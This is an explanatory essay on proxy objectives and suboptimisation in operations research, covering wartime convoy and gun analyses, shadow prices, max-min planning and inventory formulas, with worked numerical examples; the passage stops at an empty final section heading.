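# Proxy objectives in computer-optimised systems: suboptimisation, conflicting measures of effectiveness, and choosing what to optimise

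## What an optimising program is told to do

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of a goal they cannot easily measure or write down. Firms, armies and government departments rely on proxies whenever they give a planning problem to a computer, because a computer can rank plans only by a number that someone has told it how to calculate. A plan can score very well on the proxy but serve the goal badly. Most knowledge of this problem comes from economics and from operations research, the applied science of using quantitative analysis to help run organisations.

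### The parts of the problem

An optimisation problem has three parts. The decision variables are the quantities the planner can choose. The objective function is a formula in those variables whose value the program must make as large or as small as possible. The constraints are limits that every acceptable plan must satisfy, whatever its score on the objective function.

Take an invented workshop that makes pumps, and also repair kits for the pumps it sold in earlier years. Let x be the number of pumps it makes in a week and y the number of kits. A pump earns $40 of profit and a kit earns $15. A pump takes two hours of machine time and one hour of labour, a kit takes one hour of each, and the workshop has 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours a week. The whole problem is then:

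maximise 40x + 15y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 (machine time), x + y ≤ 80 (labour), and x and y not negative.

Because every formula here is linear, no plan inside the region that the constraints allow beats the best of its four corners, so the search only has to compare those corners. The last column of the table shows the same plans with a kit valued at $25.

| Pumps | Kits | Profit, kit at $15 | Score, kit at $25 |
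|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 | 60 | $1,700 | $2,300 |
| 0 | 80 | $1,200 | $2,000 |

When the profit on a kit is $15, the program returns a plan of 50 pumps and no kits. Suppose the owner also wants her old customers' pumps to keep running, because those customers will buy the next pump. The problem doesn't include that goal, so a better algorithm would only return the same plan sooner. The calculation uses eight numbers (two profits, four hourly requirements and two limits), and an owner who plans to close the shop at Christmas gets the same plan as one who plans to leave it to her children if both enter the same numbers.

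She can put the wish into the problem in at least two ways. She can add a constraint, such as requiring y to be at least 20, and the best plan becomes 40 pumps and 20 kits, for a profit of $1,900. Or she can decide that the goodwill from each kit is worth $10 and raise its value to $25, and the best plan becomes 20 pumps and 60 kits. The same wish leads to two very different weekly plans, and she can't choose between them by arithmetic. The second method is also sensitive to the value she picks. The best plan has no kits if each is valued below $20, because a machine hour spent on pumps earns $20, but it has 60 if the value is just above $20.

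Early teaching examples were similar in scale. *The Analysts' Bookshelf* (1953), the book-review column of the American operations research journal, described a new primer on linear programming, the method just used. The primer's main example is a seller of mixed nuts who wants the largest profit given the prices, the minimum contents of each mixture and the supply of each kind of nut. Programs in practical use may have thousands of variables, but they have the same three parts.

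### Goal, measure and formula

The workshop's goal is a business that lasts. Its measure is weekly profit, and its objective function, 40x + 15y, is one way of writing that measure down. People who work with these programs often use the three terms interchangeably, which causes a good deal of trouble.

A measure of effectiveness is a number used to judge how well an operation serves its purpose. Writers in this field also call it a criterion. When the number stands in for a goal that is hard to measure or formulate, it is a proxy. Most criteria are proxies by that definition, and McKean (1953), an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, made this point in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* long before the word "proxy" became common. He argued that a firm would like to compare its total profit under each policy, and an individual would like to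 compare total well-being. Nobody can project those totals, so analysts look at some "proximate" indicator and hope that it moves the same way.

His own example was a machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts to customers. Ideally the firm would trace each delivery system's effect on sales, revenue, costs and finally profit. It cannot do this with any confidence, so it uses a more manageable criterion, such as the cheapest way to give 48-hour service. That criterion leaves out whether deliveries are reliable and whether the parts arrive intact, which both matter to customers. Even profit is an ambiguous goal when the future is uncertain. One policy may earn more this year and less next year. Another may earn more in every year on average but carry some risk of a ruinous loss. An instruction to maximise profit does not determine which policy to choose until someone has specified how the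 firm should weigh risk and delay.

So the formula can misstate the measure, as when the $15 is last year's figure, or the measure can be a poor sign of the goal. Better bookkeeping will fix only the first problem.

The second kind of error is hardest to catch in a socio-technical system, meaning one whose results depend on people and institutions as well as machines, and in which the people react to the rules. The workshop is a small one. Customers who cannot get a repair kit may buy their next pump from somebody else, and then the $40 in the objective function, which looked like a fact about pumps, starts to fall. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a target for control, generalises the point.)

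### From convoys to computers

The measure of effectiveness became a working tool during the Second World War. British scientists had begun studying military operations in the late 1930s, when the new radar stations could detect aircraft but the air force still had to learn how to use the information to direct its fighters. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, a blogger's history, notes that the people who did this work came from fields as different as physics and botany. In the United States, the Naval Submarine League dates the Navy's antisubmarine research group to May 1942, under the MIT physicist Philip Morse. By June, according to HistoryNet, the group was attached directly to the staff of Admiral King, the Navy's commander.

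After the war Morse and a colleague wrote up the methods. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, defined the field as a scientific way of giving executives a quantitative basis for decisions about the operations they control. In many cases, they added, the choice of a measure of effectiveness is the "all-important decision" in the analysis. Atlantic convoys were one such case. An attack by U-boats sank about the same number of merchant ships whether the convoy was large or small, which seemed to mean that large convoys gave no protection. The number that mattered was the share of all crossing ships that the U-boats sank. An attack that sinks three ships takes a tenth of a convoy of thirty and only a twentieth of a convoy of sixty. The navies enlarged their convoys, and the gain exceeded the prediction, because the better-escorted convoys became so costly to attack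 that the U-boats went elsewhere. (The enemy, too, was part of the system and reacted to the rules.)

A well-chosen measure also let the analysts compare operations with no obvious similarity. In late 1942 Britain could use its patrol aircraft to escort convoys, hunt submarines in the Bay of Biscay or bomb the submarines' bases. Morse and Kimball measured all three in merchant ships saved per hundred flights. About 1,100 bombing flights did enough damage to keep submarines in port for an estimated total of 15 submarine-months. A submarine at sea sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or roughly one per hundred flights. Hunting in the Bay saved four or five per hundred flights, routine escort about three, and escorting only convoys already under threat about thirty.

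They did not think such figures should settle a decision, because a unit of comparison always omits something. Their standard example was the effect of bombing on morale, which mattered but could not be expressed in numbers. They wanted the analyst to supply the figures and point out what those figures omitted, and the executive to consider politics, morale and tradition before deciding. An optimising program that issues the plan directly has no such step unless somebody deliberately keeps one.

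Their book drew on very little machine computation. Simple arithmetic had been enough for many of the wartime problems, and only a few had needed the new computing machines. They expected the methods to spread to industry and civil government, and already cited studies of bus routes, mail-order sales and advertising. A. M. Mood, a RAND analyst who reviewed the book in *The Analysts' Bookshelf*, pointed out that firms had been analysing their stocks, prices and assembly lines for at least a couple of generations. Computers made larger analyses possible. By 1973 RAND had a computer model of air war, called TALLY, that tracked up to a hundred airbases and twenty types of aircraft on each side, with a companion model for the fighting on the ground. But *Measures of Effectiveness and the TALLY* (1973) acknowledges in its abstract that choosing the measures "still depends on judgment and taste."

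### The guns on the merchant ships

Morse and Kimball describe the case of British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, which suffered badly from air attack early in the war. Some ships were given anti-aircraft guns, but the guns were expensive, other places needed them, and merchant crews had little time to train. The argument over whether to keep installing them lasted nearly a year. When analysts went through the reports, they found that gunners had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks, so by that measure the guns were not worth installing.

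After somebody asked what the guns were for, the analysts sorted the attacks again, this time by what happened to the ship. The guns were meant to protect the ship, and they could do that without hitting anything if they spoiled the pilot's aim. According to Naval Gazing, a ship attacked by low-level bombers had a 25 per cent chance of being sunk if it did not fire and a 10 per cent chance if it did. The results for dive-bombing were similar. Over a hundred attacks, that difference amounts to 15 ships saved, compared with four aircraft destroyed, so the guns were kept.

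Both measures came from records of the same operation and required no mathematics beyond division, so the reversal was due entirely to the choice of what to count.

The second measure is much better than the first, but it is less conclusive than people usually make it sound. The data came from combat records, not an experiment, and Morse and Kimball warn elsewhere in the book that naive statistics on such data can mislead. A ship that never fired may have been taken by surprise, and a surprised ship is probably easier to sink with or without a gun. This could explain some of the gap between 25 and 10 per cent.

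Mood had a different objection, which was that the analysis still stopped too early. If aircraft attacked a given ship once in a hundred voyages, a gun would save 0.15 of a ship per hundred voyages, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on what the gun cost and what it could have done elsewhere. He wanted the attack rate and those other figures, and a comparison with other ways of reducing the danger. The book includes a case that supports him. Nets hung from a ship's side stopped torpedoes, and the analysts estimated that they had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes. But the Allies had fitted nets to 590 ships, at about twice the value of what the nets had saved. The programme was a loss even though the nets looked good when judged by protection per attack, and the analysts recommended that no more ships be fitted.

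Mood also made fun of the book's opening anecdote, in which an analyst at an army camp gets rid of the queue for washing mess kits. Soldiers took three times as long to wash a kit as to rinse it, so he turned one of the two rinsing tubs into a third washing tub. Mood invented a mess sergeant who explains that two rinsing tubs had kept the bacteria down, and that with only one, nearly a third of the outfit fell ill. The story is a joke, but it shows the same problem as the workshop with no repair kits. The analyst improved his measure, the length of the queue, but harmed the soldiers' health, which he had not written down.

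### The criterion problem

Charles Hitch, also an economist at RAND, thought these were symptoms of a general neglect of the choice of criterion. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), he complained that operations researchers usually adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". A payoff function is what this field now calls an objective function. If several came to mind, they ran the calculation with each and compromised among the results, or left a commander to do so.

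Three years later, in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) was still complaining that analysts laboured over and debated the choice of mathematical model, when in his experience the results of a study depended far more on the criterion. His example was a proposal to arrange the warships that screen a convoy so as to maximise the probability of preventing enemy submarines from getting through. The best way to do that is to keep every ship in harbour. If a constraint rules that out, the next best answer is an extremely dense screen, which uses so many warships that there can be only a few screens, and perhaps too few convoys to keep supplies moving across the Atlantic. Another constraint could prevent that, but Hitch advised distrusting any criterion that needs repeated hedging to stop it giving absurd answers, because the trouble lies in the objective itself.

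Hitch suspected that capable people chose criteria carelessly because they thought the subject beneath them. On this explanation, they saw that criteria involve value judgements, did not regard those as science, and hurried on to the scientific part of the work. The habit seems to have lasted. Raisbeck (1979), in *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, concluded from his own experience that he and many others had more often spent too little effort on selecting measures than too much, and that taking time from the rest of the analysis to select them properly was usually worthwhile.

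Hitch argued that calculating with the wrong criterion answers the wrong question, and he feared that quantitative methods used in this way could prove "worse than useless" to their new clients in government and industry. The 4 per cent figure for the merchant ships' guns was a good measure of how often the gunners brought down a plane. Another year of records would have made it more exact, but a decision based on it would still have removed the guns.

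## Suboptimisation: improving a part at the expense of the whole

Hitch complained that careless analysts choose some bad criteria, but careful analysts still face a difficulty that comes from the size of organisations. Nobody can plan a whole firm at once, so the directors divide the budget among departments, the head of each department divides a share among projects, and a foreman decides who works on which machine. McKean used the word suboptimisation for any choice that an administrator below the top level makes from a fairly narrow list of options. He did not mean it as a criticism. He pointed out that people do the same at home when they decide how much of their income to spend on food, clothing and housing, and later choose a pair of shoes without reconsidering the rent.

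Many people now use "suboptimisation" as a complaint that someone improved a part by its own criterion and left the whole worse off. McKean listed criteria that look sensible inside a department but can reduce the firm's profit, such as sales per dollar of selling expense, production cost per unit and the number of rejects per month. A sales manager can raise the first by calling only on customers who were going to buy anyway. A foreman can reduce rejects by slowing the line. Government offices have no profit figure to check their criteria against, so those criteria can drift further from the goals of the whole. McKean mentions an office that judges its efficiency by letters written per typist.

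Ratios like these cause particular trouble because they ignore scale. CSBA's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a report from an American defence think tank, quotes an example that McKean published in 1964. One bombing system, already in service, would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion, and another would destroy 200 targets for $50 billion. The existing system would destroy more targets per billion dollars (10 compared with 4), but McKean observed that it "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively."

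### Hitch's test and the size of convoys

Hitch distinguished harmless from harmful suboptimisation by testing whether the criterion for a low-level problem is consistent with the criteria at higher levels. His impenetrable convoy screen fails the test because it would leave too few merchant ships sailing. Hitch thought an analyst could apply the test by recognising the general features of the larger problem, without solving it. He called this a happy circumstance because it makes useful operations research possible.

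The wartime decision to enlarge the Atlantic convoys is a harder case for the test than it first appears. The share of ships sunk was a far better measure than the number sunk per attack. But the convoys' purpose was to deliver cargo, and Naval Gazing notes that large convoys were generally slower, because ships lose speed keeping station, and that they strained the ports more. Both effects reduce the number of crossings a ship can make in a year, which the share of ships sunk per crossing doesn't measure.

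Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 merchant ships make eight loaded crossings a year in small convoys and lose 2 per cent of ships on each crossing, or make seven in large convoys and lose 1 per cent. If we ignore the shrinking of the fleet during the year, the small convoys deliver 7,840 cargoes and lose 160 ships, while the large ones deliver 6,930 cargoes and lose 70. The large convoys therefore save 90 ships but deliver 910 fewer cargoes. Those 90 ships would need nearly a year and a half to make up the difference, so (leaving the crews' lives aside) the better policy depends on how long the war will last and how quickly the shipyards can replace losses.

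Patrick Blackett, the physicist who led the Admiralty's analysts, knew that he was contradicting naval doctrine. Before recommending the change, according to the Naval Submarine League, he asked himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to be in if they had to sail to America. This was a fair test of whether he believed his numbers, but it also leaves out tonnage delivered, because a parent would be thinking only about survival. He was probably right all the same, because a ship that survives can go on carrying cargo. A full defence of the decision would still need figures for speed and time in port.

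### When separate solutions add up

Hitch wrote in 1953 that economic theory was the only discipline he knew of that had tried to work out how lower-level and higher-level suboptimisation are related. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, a paper from the same year, starts from that remark and applies the economists' tools to military allocation. The central result concerns a scarce resource shared by several users.

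Suppose a firm owns seven trucks and two departments want them. The delivery department gains 10x − x² from having x trucks, in thousands of dollars a week, and the sales department gains 16y − y² from having y. If each department could take as many as it wanted, delivery would take five and sales eight. The firm can find the best split by giving each truck in turn to the department that would gain more from it. Successive trucks are worth 15, 13, 11, 9, 7 and 5 to sales, and 9, 7 and 5 to delivery. The best split is therefore five trucks for sales and two for delivery, for a total gain of $71,000 a week.

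At that split the last truck brought in 7 in each department, and one more would bring in 5 in either, so moving a truck from one to the other can't help. Where the resource can vary smoothly, the slopes must be equal at the best split: 10 − 2x = 16 − 2y, which together with x + y = 7 gives x = 2, y = 5 and a common slope of 6. This slope is the shadow price of a truck, the gain in the firm's objective function from one more unit of the scarce resource. Charging departments the shadow price can also replace central planning. If the firm charges each department $6,000 a week per truck and lets it hire as many as it likes, delivery hires two and sales five, and neither manager needs to know anything about the other's business.

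Economists called the principle of equal returns at the margin the "Golden Rule" of allocation. Marshall (1953) proved the theorem behind it for a simple case in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*. McKean pointed out that the cost of using a firm's idle trucks for deliveries is the most they could bring in elsewhere, not what the firm originally paid for them. That might be their salvage value, or much more if another department could use them.

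The truck example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the payoffs are separable, meaning that the firm's total is a sum of terms, each depending on only one department's trucks. The second is that each extra truck is worth less than the one before. Without diminishing returns, equalising the margins can lead to the worst plan. If x trucks were worth x² to either department, splitting six trucks evenly would equalise the margins and yield 18, while giving all six to one department would yield 36.

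A coordinator at the top does not need the second assumption. In *On Suboptimization*, written at the Center for Naval Analyses, Danskin (1966) called it a trivial fact that if payoffs are separable, one can fix a split of the resource, solve each part within its share, and repeat this for every possible split to find the best total. With seven trucks there are only eight splits to try. The departments still do most of the work, but the coordinator has to compare the totals.

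The first assumption is much harder to do without, or even to check. CSBA describes a 1951 RAND paper by six economists, including Hitch and Marshall, that proposed treating the social value of a bombing system as the sum of an objectives function (targets destroyed, say) and a cost function. The economists took the idea from a mathematical technique for separating variables. They admitted that nobody had the full social utility function or knew how to derive it, so nobody could confirm that it could be separated in this way. Hitch later gave an example where the objectives plainly can't be separated. Formations of antisubmarine ships both protect convoys and hunt submarines, and he warned against finding the best formation for each purpose and then somehow combining the two, because the best compromise might be a formation that neither search had identified.

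### A cost that neither department pays

Separability fails whenever one department's choice changes the value of another department's choice. Suppose two departments each gain 10x − x² from running at level x. Each manager finds that the best level is 5, which gives a score of 25. But suppose the two activities also interfere with each other, perhaps because they share a loading dock, and the firm loses 2xy when one runs at x and the other at y. With both at 5, the loss is 50, which cancels the departments' combined gain. The firm earns nothing, although each manager has achieved the highest possible score on the criterion that head office set.

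The firm's total is 10x − x² + 10y − y² − 2xy, which simplifies to 10(x + y) − (x + y)². It is greatest when x + y = 5, and the value is then 25. Running each department at 2.5 is the even-handed way to get there. (Closing one and leaving the other at 5 would do as well, an option that neither manager is likely to propose.)

The firm can reach the joint optimum without planning both departments centrally by charging each department for the harm it does to the other. At the optimum, one more unit of activity in the first department raises the loss by 2y, which is 5. If each department pays 5 per unit, its manager maximises 10x − x² − 5x and chooses 2.5. The charge is another shadow price.

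| Arrangement | Level of each department | Earned by both | Lost through interference | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Loss divided equally between them | 3.33 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Charge of 5 per unit | 2.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Charge of 10 per unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row requires no price calculation. The accountants put half the loss on each department's books, so each manager bears half of the harm he causes, and the firm recovers nearly nine-tenths of what it could have. The last row shows how a correct formula can produce the wrong charge. An accountant who measured the harm while both departments were running at 5 would find that an extra unit costs the firm 10, but a charge of 10 shuts both departments down. The harm then falls to zero, the firm abolishes the charge at its next review, and both departments go back to 5. The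 right price is the harm per unit at the optimum, which nobody can observe until the firm gets there. If the firm adjusts the charge in small steps, the charge will settle at 5, but that takes time and a stable business.

McKean thought that dividing a firm into departments made people more likely to overlook such effects, because managers feel their own costs directly and barely notice other people's. If his machinery firm bought trucks to deliver parts, it might have to send its other goods by rail in less than full carloads, at a higher rate that another department would pay. The firm could also paint advertisements on the trucks, which would help sales, but an analyst comparing trucks with air freight for the delivery department might never count that benefit. He compared this with the gap between private and social costs in economics, where the owner of a factory that burns soft coal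 ignores the neighbours' laundry bills and perhaps their doctors' bills. Similarly, what is best for a stockroom can differ from what is best for the assembly line it supplies, and an oil company's reserves can differ from what a country needs in an embargo.

The American armed forces were already experimenting with internal prices when McKean spoke in 1953. The Navy had begun to sell clothing, printing and sea transport to military units that had previously requisitioned them free. McKean expected this to work for clothing, because people who buy their own uniforms out of an allowance look after them, and the Defense Department wants them to. He did not recommend it for rifles and hand grenades, because soldiers who had to buy their weapons from the same allowance might make choices that suited them and not the army. A price gives managers a reason to economise on an item, but somebody at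 a higher level still has to decide whether the organisation wants them to.

### An opponent who sees the plan

Danskin's main result is that judging a plan by its parts can be misleading, even when the payoffs add up, if an opponent can see the plan and respond to it. This is a max-min problem, in which the planner chooses first, the opponent then does as much damage as possible, and the planner wants the choice that leaves the best result afterwards.

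An invented example shows why. A firm has two warehouses, A and B, each with one worker who can either guard the stock or load trucks. A worker who loads trucks earns the firm 1. A thief watches both warehouses and then robs one. He takes 10 from a warehouse if it is unguarded, but only 4 from A or 3 from B if it is guarded.

| Worker at A | Worker at B | Thief robs | Firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|
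| Guards | Guards | A | −4 |
| Guards | Loads | B | −9 |
| Loads | Guards | A | −9 |
| Loads | Loads | Either | −8 |

Both workers should guard, and the thief will then go to A. But suppose the managers plan separately, and the manager of B learns, correctly, that the thief goes to A under the best plan. She has no robbery to prevent, so she tells her worker to load trucks, and the thief goes to B instead. If head office tells the managers to expect him at B, the manager of A makes the same mistake. No assumed split of the thief's attention between the warehouses leads the managers to the plan with two guards. The guard at B is worth having because he keeps the thief away, but B's records would show a guard and no thefts, so his wage would look wasted.

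Danskin's own example has three systems. One side divides a unit of resources among them, and the other side, having seen this, divides a unit too. When he solved the three together, the first side put 0.465 into the first system, nothing into the second and 0.535 into the third, and the opponent put 0.615 against the first and 0.385 against the third. He then solved the first two systems as a separate pair, keeping each side's total for the pair the same. This solution put 0.031 into the second system, which the full solution leaves empty. An analyst who grouped the systems this way could not have reached the right plan. The amounts are small and he calculated them on a slide rule, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a general principle.

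According to the published version of 1968, also called *On Suboptimization*, the principle fails when the max-min is less than the min-max, that is, when the planner does worse by choosing before the opponent than after. The firm with the warehouses loses 4 when it has to commit first. If the thief had to commit first, the firm could put a guard in his way, set the other worker to loading, and lose at most 3. Danskin showed that the game can still be solved piece by piece when the order of choosing makes no difference because each side has a single plan that is best against the other's.

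### Does optimising the components ruin the system?

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, made the danger of suboptimisation his first rule of systems engineering: "If you optimize individual components, you will probably ruin the system performance." The rule appears in *Learning to Learn* (Hamming, 2003), a set of slides based on his lectures. His claim is much stronger than Hitch's or McKean's.

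One of his examples was a differential analyser, a machine that solves differential equations, in this case with electrical circuits. Its builders improved the amplifiers, but the machine then performed worse because its grounding was inadequate for the upgrade. All the amplifiers shared the ground, just as the two departments shared the loading dock, and testing one amplifier on a bench would not have revealed the problem.

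Hamming's other main example was the teaching of mathematics. Colleges divide the subject into separate courses, and the connections between its ideas get lost. Students also suboptimise when they cram for each final exam, and Hamming wondered whether they could pass a single test covering their whole field. The mechanism is plausible, but it's harder to say that it has ruined anything. A lecturer who improves the algebra course may well leave students knowing more mathematics overall, even if a well-planned degree would have taught them more.

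That difference affects whether the word "probably" is justified. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization* gives a more cautious definition, taken from IIASA, an international institute for systems analysis. Under that definition, solving every partial problem will usually fail to optimise the larger one, and treating the parts together could usually do better. Falling short of the best possible result is common, but further conditions must hold for the system to end up worse than it was before.

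In the example of the two departments, the harm from separate optimisation depends on how strongly they are connected. Let the loss from interference be cxy, where c measures the strength of the connection. If each department still chooses 5, the firm gets 50 − 25c, while the joint optimum gives 100/(2 + c). With c at 0.2, the firm gets 45 out of a possible 45.5, and the difference would hardly cover a central planner's salary. With c at 1 it gets 25 out of 33.3, and with c at 2 it gets nothing out of 25. The result also depends on where the departments start. Suppose both had been running at a low level of 1. With c at 1, letting each manager optimise raises the firm's total from 17 to 25, which is better but still below the optimum. With c at 2, the same change lowers the total from 16 to 0. If the firm had started at its joint optimum, separate optimisation would do harm at any value of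 c except zero.

So Hamming's rule is most believable for systems whose parts interact strongly and whose designers have already adjusted them to one another. A working analogue computer fits this description, as do many of the machines engineers of his generation would have been asked to improve. His "probably" has little support as a claim about systems in general, because he offered striking cases but no count of how often component improvements succeed, and people seldom report the cases where a better component simply improved the machine. Exactly separable payoffs are rare, which favours Hamming's rule, but nearly separable ones are common, partly because engineers and managers work to keep parts from interfering with one another.

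### Where the whole ends

Every analyst suboptimises, so suboptimising is not in itself grounds for objecting to an analysis. The IIASA definition gives the example of optimising a city's streetcars, which is a suboptimisation if the aim is to improve all the city's public transport. Public transport is in turn only part of what a city has to provide. McKean argued that a complete optimisation would have to compare everything a firm might buy, since bookkeepers and overhead cranes compete for the same money, and allow for every event outside the planner's control. For example, the best delivery system for the machinery firm might change completely if management moved the plant next year. Hitch and McKean wrote in 1960, in a passage that CSBA quotes, that trying to maximise a social welfare function for national security was "completely impractical and sterile", and that analysts had to break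 such problems into manageable pieces.

The reply is correct, so a critic can't object merely that an analysis has left something out. The critic has to name an effect that crosses the boundary and give some reason to think it is large. But some boundaries are still better than others. McKean proposed that the person solving the small problem should use the criterion that top executives would use if they had to examine that problem themselves. This is useful inside a firm, where the executives can say what they want. It helps less with the soft coal, because executives may be content to leave the neighbours' laundry out of the accounts. An analyst can't use a theorem about separability to settle where to stop counting, because that is partly a decision about whose losses matter.

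A study's boundary is defensible if the effects outside it would not change the ranking of the options inside. An analyst can often check this with a rough estimate. A delivery study comparing trucks with air freight can leave out the advertising on the trucks' sides if trucks are far better without it, but not if the two options are close. Analysts need more caution when people will react to the plan, because Danskin's result shows that assuming in advance how they will behave can give the wrong answer even when the calculations are correct. Hamming's slides mention a test of the Nike anti-aircraft missile against a single drone flying straight and level at a known height. The actual problem was to coordinate many missiles against many aircraft and protect the most valuable targets, and shooting down the drone, however many times, could not show whether the system would do that.

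Analysts can also draw the boundary too wide. In the late 1940s the Air Force asked RAND to study how to defend the United States against air attack, including whether such a defence was affordable. According to CSBA, half of the resulting ten-page report of 1948 covered assumptions about the Cold War, and the report concluded that one had to consider the whole structure of international relations before deciding whether a given defence was even desirable. CSBA praises the choice of criteria, and the warning may well have been sound, but the report recommended no system, so it would not have helped a planner who needed to know what to build.

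A later RAND study managed this better. In 1951 the Air Force wanted to know where to put its overseas bomber bases, for which Congress had set aside $1.5 billion. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, nearly turned the question down because it seemed so mechanical. Then he realised that overseas bases would become more vulnerable as Soviet forces improved, so the cost of a site depended on what an enemy could do to it. He and his colleagues widened the problem from choosing sites to choosing how to base the bombers, and compared four arrangements, two of which kept the aircraft in the United States and refuelled them on the way. The results gave the Air Force a more secure force and saved it a billion dollars in planned construction. But Wohlstetter still left out a large part of the problem, the choice of bombers. He took as given those the Air Force already planned to have between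 1956 and 1961, because a theoretically better force had little chance of being bought. If those plans had been open to change, the study should also have considered the bombers' range, since aircraft that can fly further have less need for overseas bases.

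## Inventory control and the costs it leaves out

A stock planner has to decide how much of each item to order and when to order it. A wholesaler may carry 100,000 items, so a rule that a computer can apply to all of them is attractive. IBM's *IMPACT* (1962), the manual for a library of inventory programs, cites firms that had cut their stocks by as much as half, and a consultancy that had cut the stocks of 100 companies by about $500 million in total. These savings were easy to see, because stock appears in a firm's accounts. The loss when somebody needs an item that is out of stock usually doesn't appear there, so a program that minimises recorded costs can leave out the very loss that stock is kept to prevent.

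### How much to order

*How Many Parts to Make at Once* (Harris, 1913) describes the basic trade-off for a factory. Setting up the machines costs the same for a small batch as for a large one, which favours large batches, but the firm pays interest on the money tied up in parts it hasn't used yet. The same reasoning applies to a firm that buys its parts.

Suppose a firm uses D units a year at a steady rate, pays K each time it places an order, and pays h to keep one unit in stock for a year. If it orders Q units at a time, it places D/Q orders a year. Its stock falls steadily from Q to zero before the next delivery, so the average stock is Q/2. The yearly cost is therefore:

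C(Q) = KD/Q + hQ/2

The first term falls as Q rises and the second term grows. The total is lowest where its slope, −KD/Q² + h/2, equals zero, which gives the economic order quantity:

Q = √(2DK/h)

A firm that uses 1,200 units a year, and pays $50 to place an order and $3 to keep a unit for a year, should order √40,000 = 200 units at a time. Placing six orders a year then costs $300, and holding an average of 100 units costs another $300, for a total of $600.

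The formula tolerates errors well. Lots of 300 would cost this firm $650 a year, and lots of 100 or 400 would cost $750. IBM calculated that if demand was half or double what the firm had assumed, the firm would pay only about 6 per cent more than necessary. It advised its customers not to search endlessly for the "true" value of each cost.

Firms had to decide which costs to count. Some companies' accountants put the cost of writing a purchase order at $20, because they included a share of fixed overheads. IBM wanted only the costs that would change if the firm placed more orders, typically 75 cents for a distributor. Both figures are correct for what they measure, but a firm that entered $20 would order about five times as much at a time as one that entered 75 cents. The cost of holding stock also depends on what else the firm could do with the money, and IBM thought only top management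 could settle that.

IBM listed seven assumptions behind the formula and admitted that two would be false for many of a distributor's items. These were that suppliers give no discount for quantity and that ordering one item doesn't affect the ordering of others. In the manual's example, an item sells 60 units a year, and the supplier charges $1 each for a few and 60 cents each for 144 or more. With an order cost of $2.50 and a holding cost of 25 per cent a year, the formula gives an order of 35 units at the full price, but the cheapest policy is to buy 144, which is more than two years' supply. *The Fifth Column*, a humorous column in a management-science journal of the 1970s, recommended that anyone still teaching the square-root formula "with a straight face" read an article on a working inventory system.

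A larger omission is the cost of running out of stock. The formula assumes that demand is known and constant, so the next delivery always arrives just as the last unit leaves, and the firm never runs out. In practice, a firm also needs some stock in case demand is higher than expected.

### How much to keep in reserve

In *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), Marschak, Arrow and Theodore Harris (not the Harris of 1913) dealt with uncertain demand. They showed how the best stock level and the best time to reorder depend on the distribution of demand, the cost of placing an order and the penalty for running out.

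The simplest case has a single selling period, such as a newspaper seller's day. Let b be the shortage cost, the loss from each unit that a customer wants and can't get, and now let h be the loss on each unit left unsold. Imagine the seller adding units to the stock one at a time. The next unit saves b if demand turns out to be high enough to use it, and wastes h if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the existing stock will be enough, the next unit is worth having as long as b(1 − p) is greater than hp. The seller should stop when the two are equal, at:

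p = b/(b + h)

This is the optimal probability of meeting all demand in the period. The seller also needs the distribution of demand to work out how much to stock. The next table assumes that demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Shortage cost | Best chance of meeting all demand | Best stock |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to h | 50% | 100 |
| 4 times h | 80% | 117 |
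| 9 times h | 90% | 126 |
| 99 times h | 99% | 147 |
| 999 times h | 99.9% | 162 |

The seller can estimate the mean and standard deviation from past sales and read h from an invoice. The choice between holding 126 units and 147 then depends on b. It includes the profit on the lost sale and the risk that the customer will go elsewhere next time or that his factory will stand idle while he waits. IBM thought it "virtually impossible" for a firm's managers to agree on the precise cost of a lost sale, particularly if they tried to put a value on goodwill.

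Suppose that h is $1 and the true shortage cost is $99, but the firm uses its profit margin of $9 instead. It then holds 126 units rather than 147. Its average loss on unsold stock falls from about $47 per period to $27, and the accounts show a saving of $20. But its average loss from shortages rises from about $7 to $94, and most of that is lost goodwill, which the accounts don't show. The manager who made the change can point to a real reduction in waste, even though the firm's total costs have more than doubled.

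Overestimating the shortage cost is less expensive than underestimating it. If the true cost is $9 and the firm uses $99, its total cost rises by about a third. So a firm that can't tell which figure is right has a reason to err towards holding more stock, although going by its accounts would lead it to hold less.

The shortage formula is only slightly more sensitive to error than the order-quantity formula. Halving b from $9 to $4.50 would raise the firm's true cost by about 8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a similar error about demand in the order-quantity formula. But b is harder to estimate. Clerks can time how long it takes to process an order, while two sensible managers could put values on a disappointed customer that differ by a factor of ten or more.

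IBM avoided the need for b by having managers choose a service level, such as a 95 per cent chance of not running out before the next delivery. The program then calculated how much stock that required. For a fictional wholesaler with about 11,000 items, IBM estimated that raising the level from 95 to 98 per cent would increase the stock required by 16 per cent, from $1,441,000 to $1,666,000. At a holding cost of 20 per cent, the extra stock would cost $45,000 a year.

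Setting a service level is better than what many firms did before. IBM complained of managers who told a stock clerk to keep inventory "as low as possible consistent with good customer service" and left him to guess what "low" and "good" meant. But a service level still implies a cost for shortages. In the single-period example, choosing 95 per cent is equivalent to setting the shortage cost b at 19 times the holding cost h, and choosing 98 per cent is equivalent to setting it at 49 times h. Managers who could never agree on a shortage cost may accept a service level without noticing that it sets that cost.

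### Two meanings of 95 per cent

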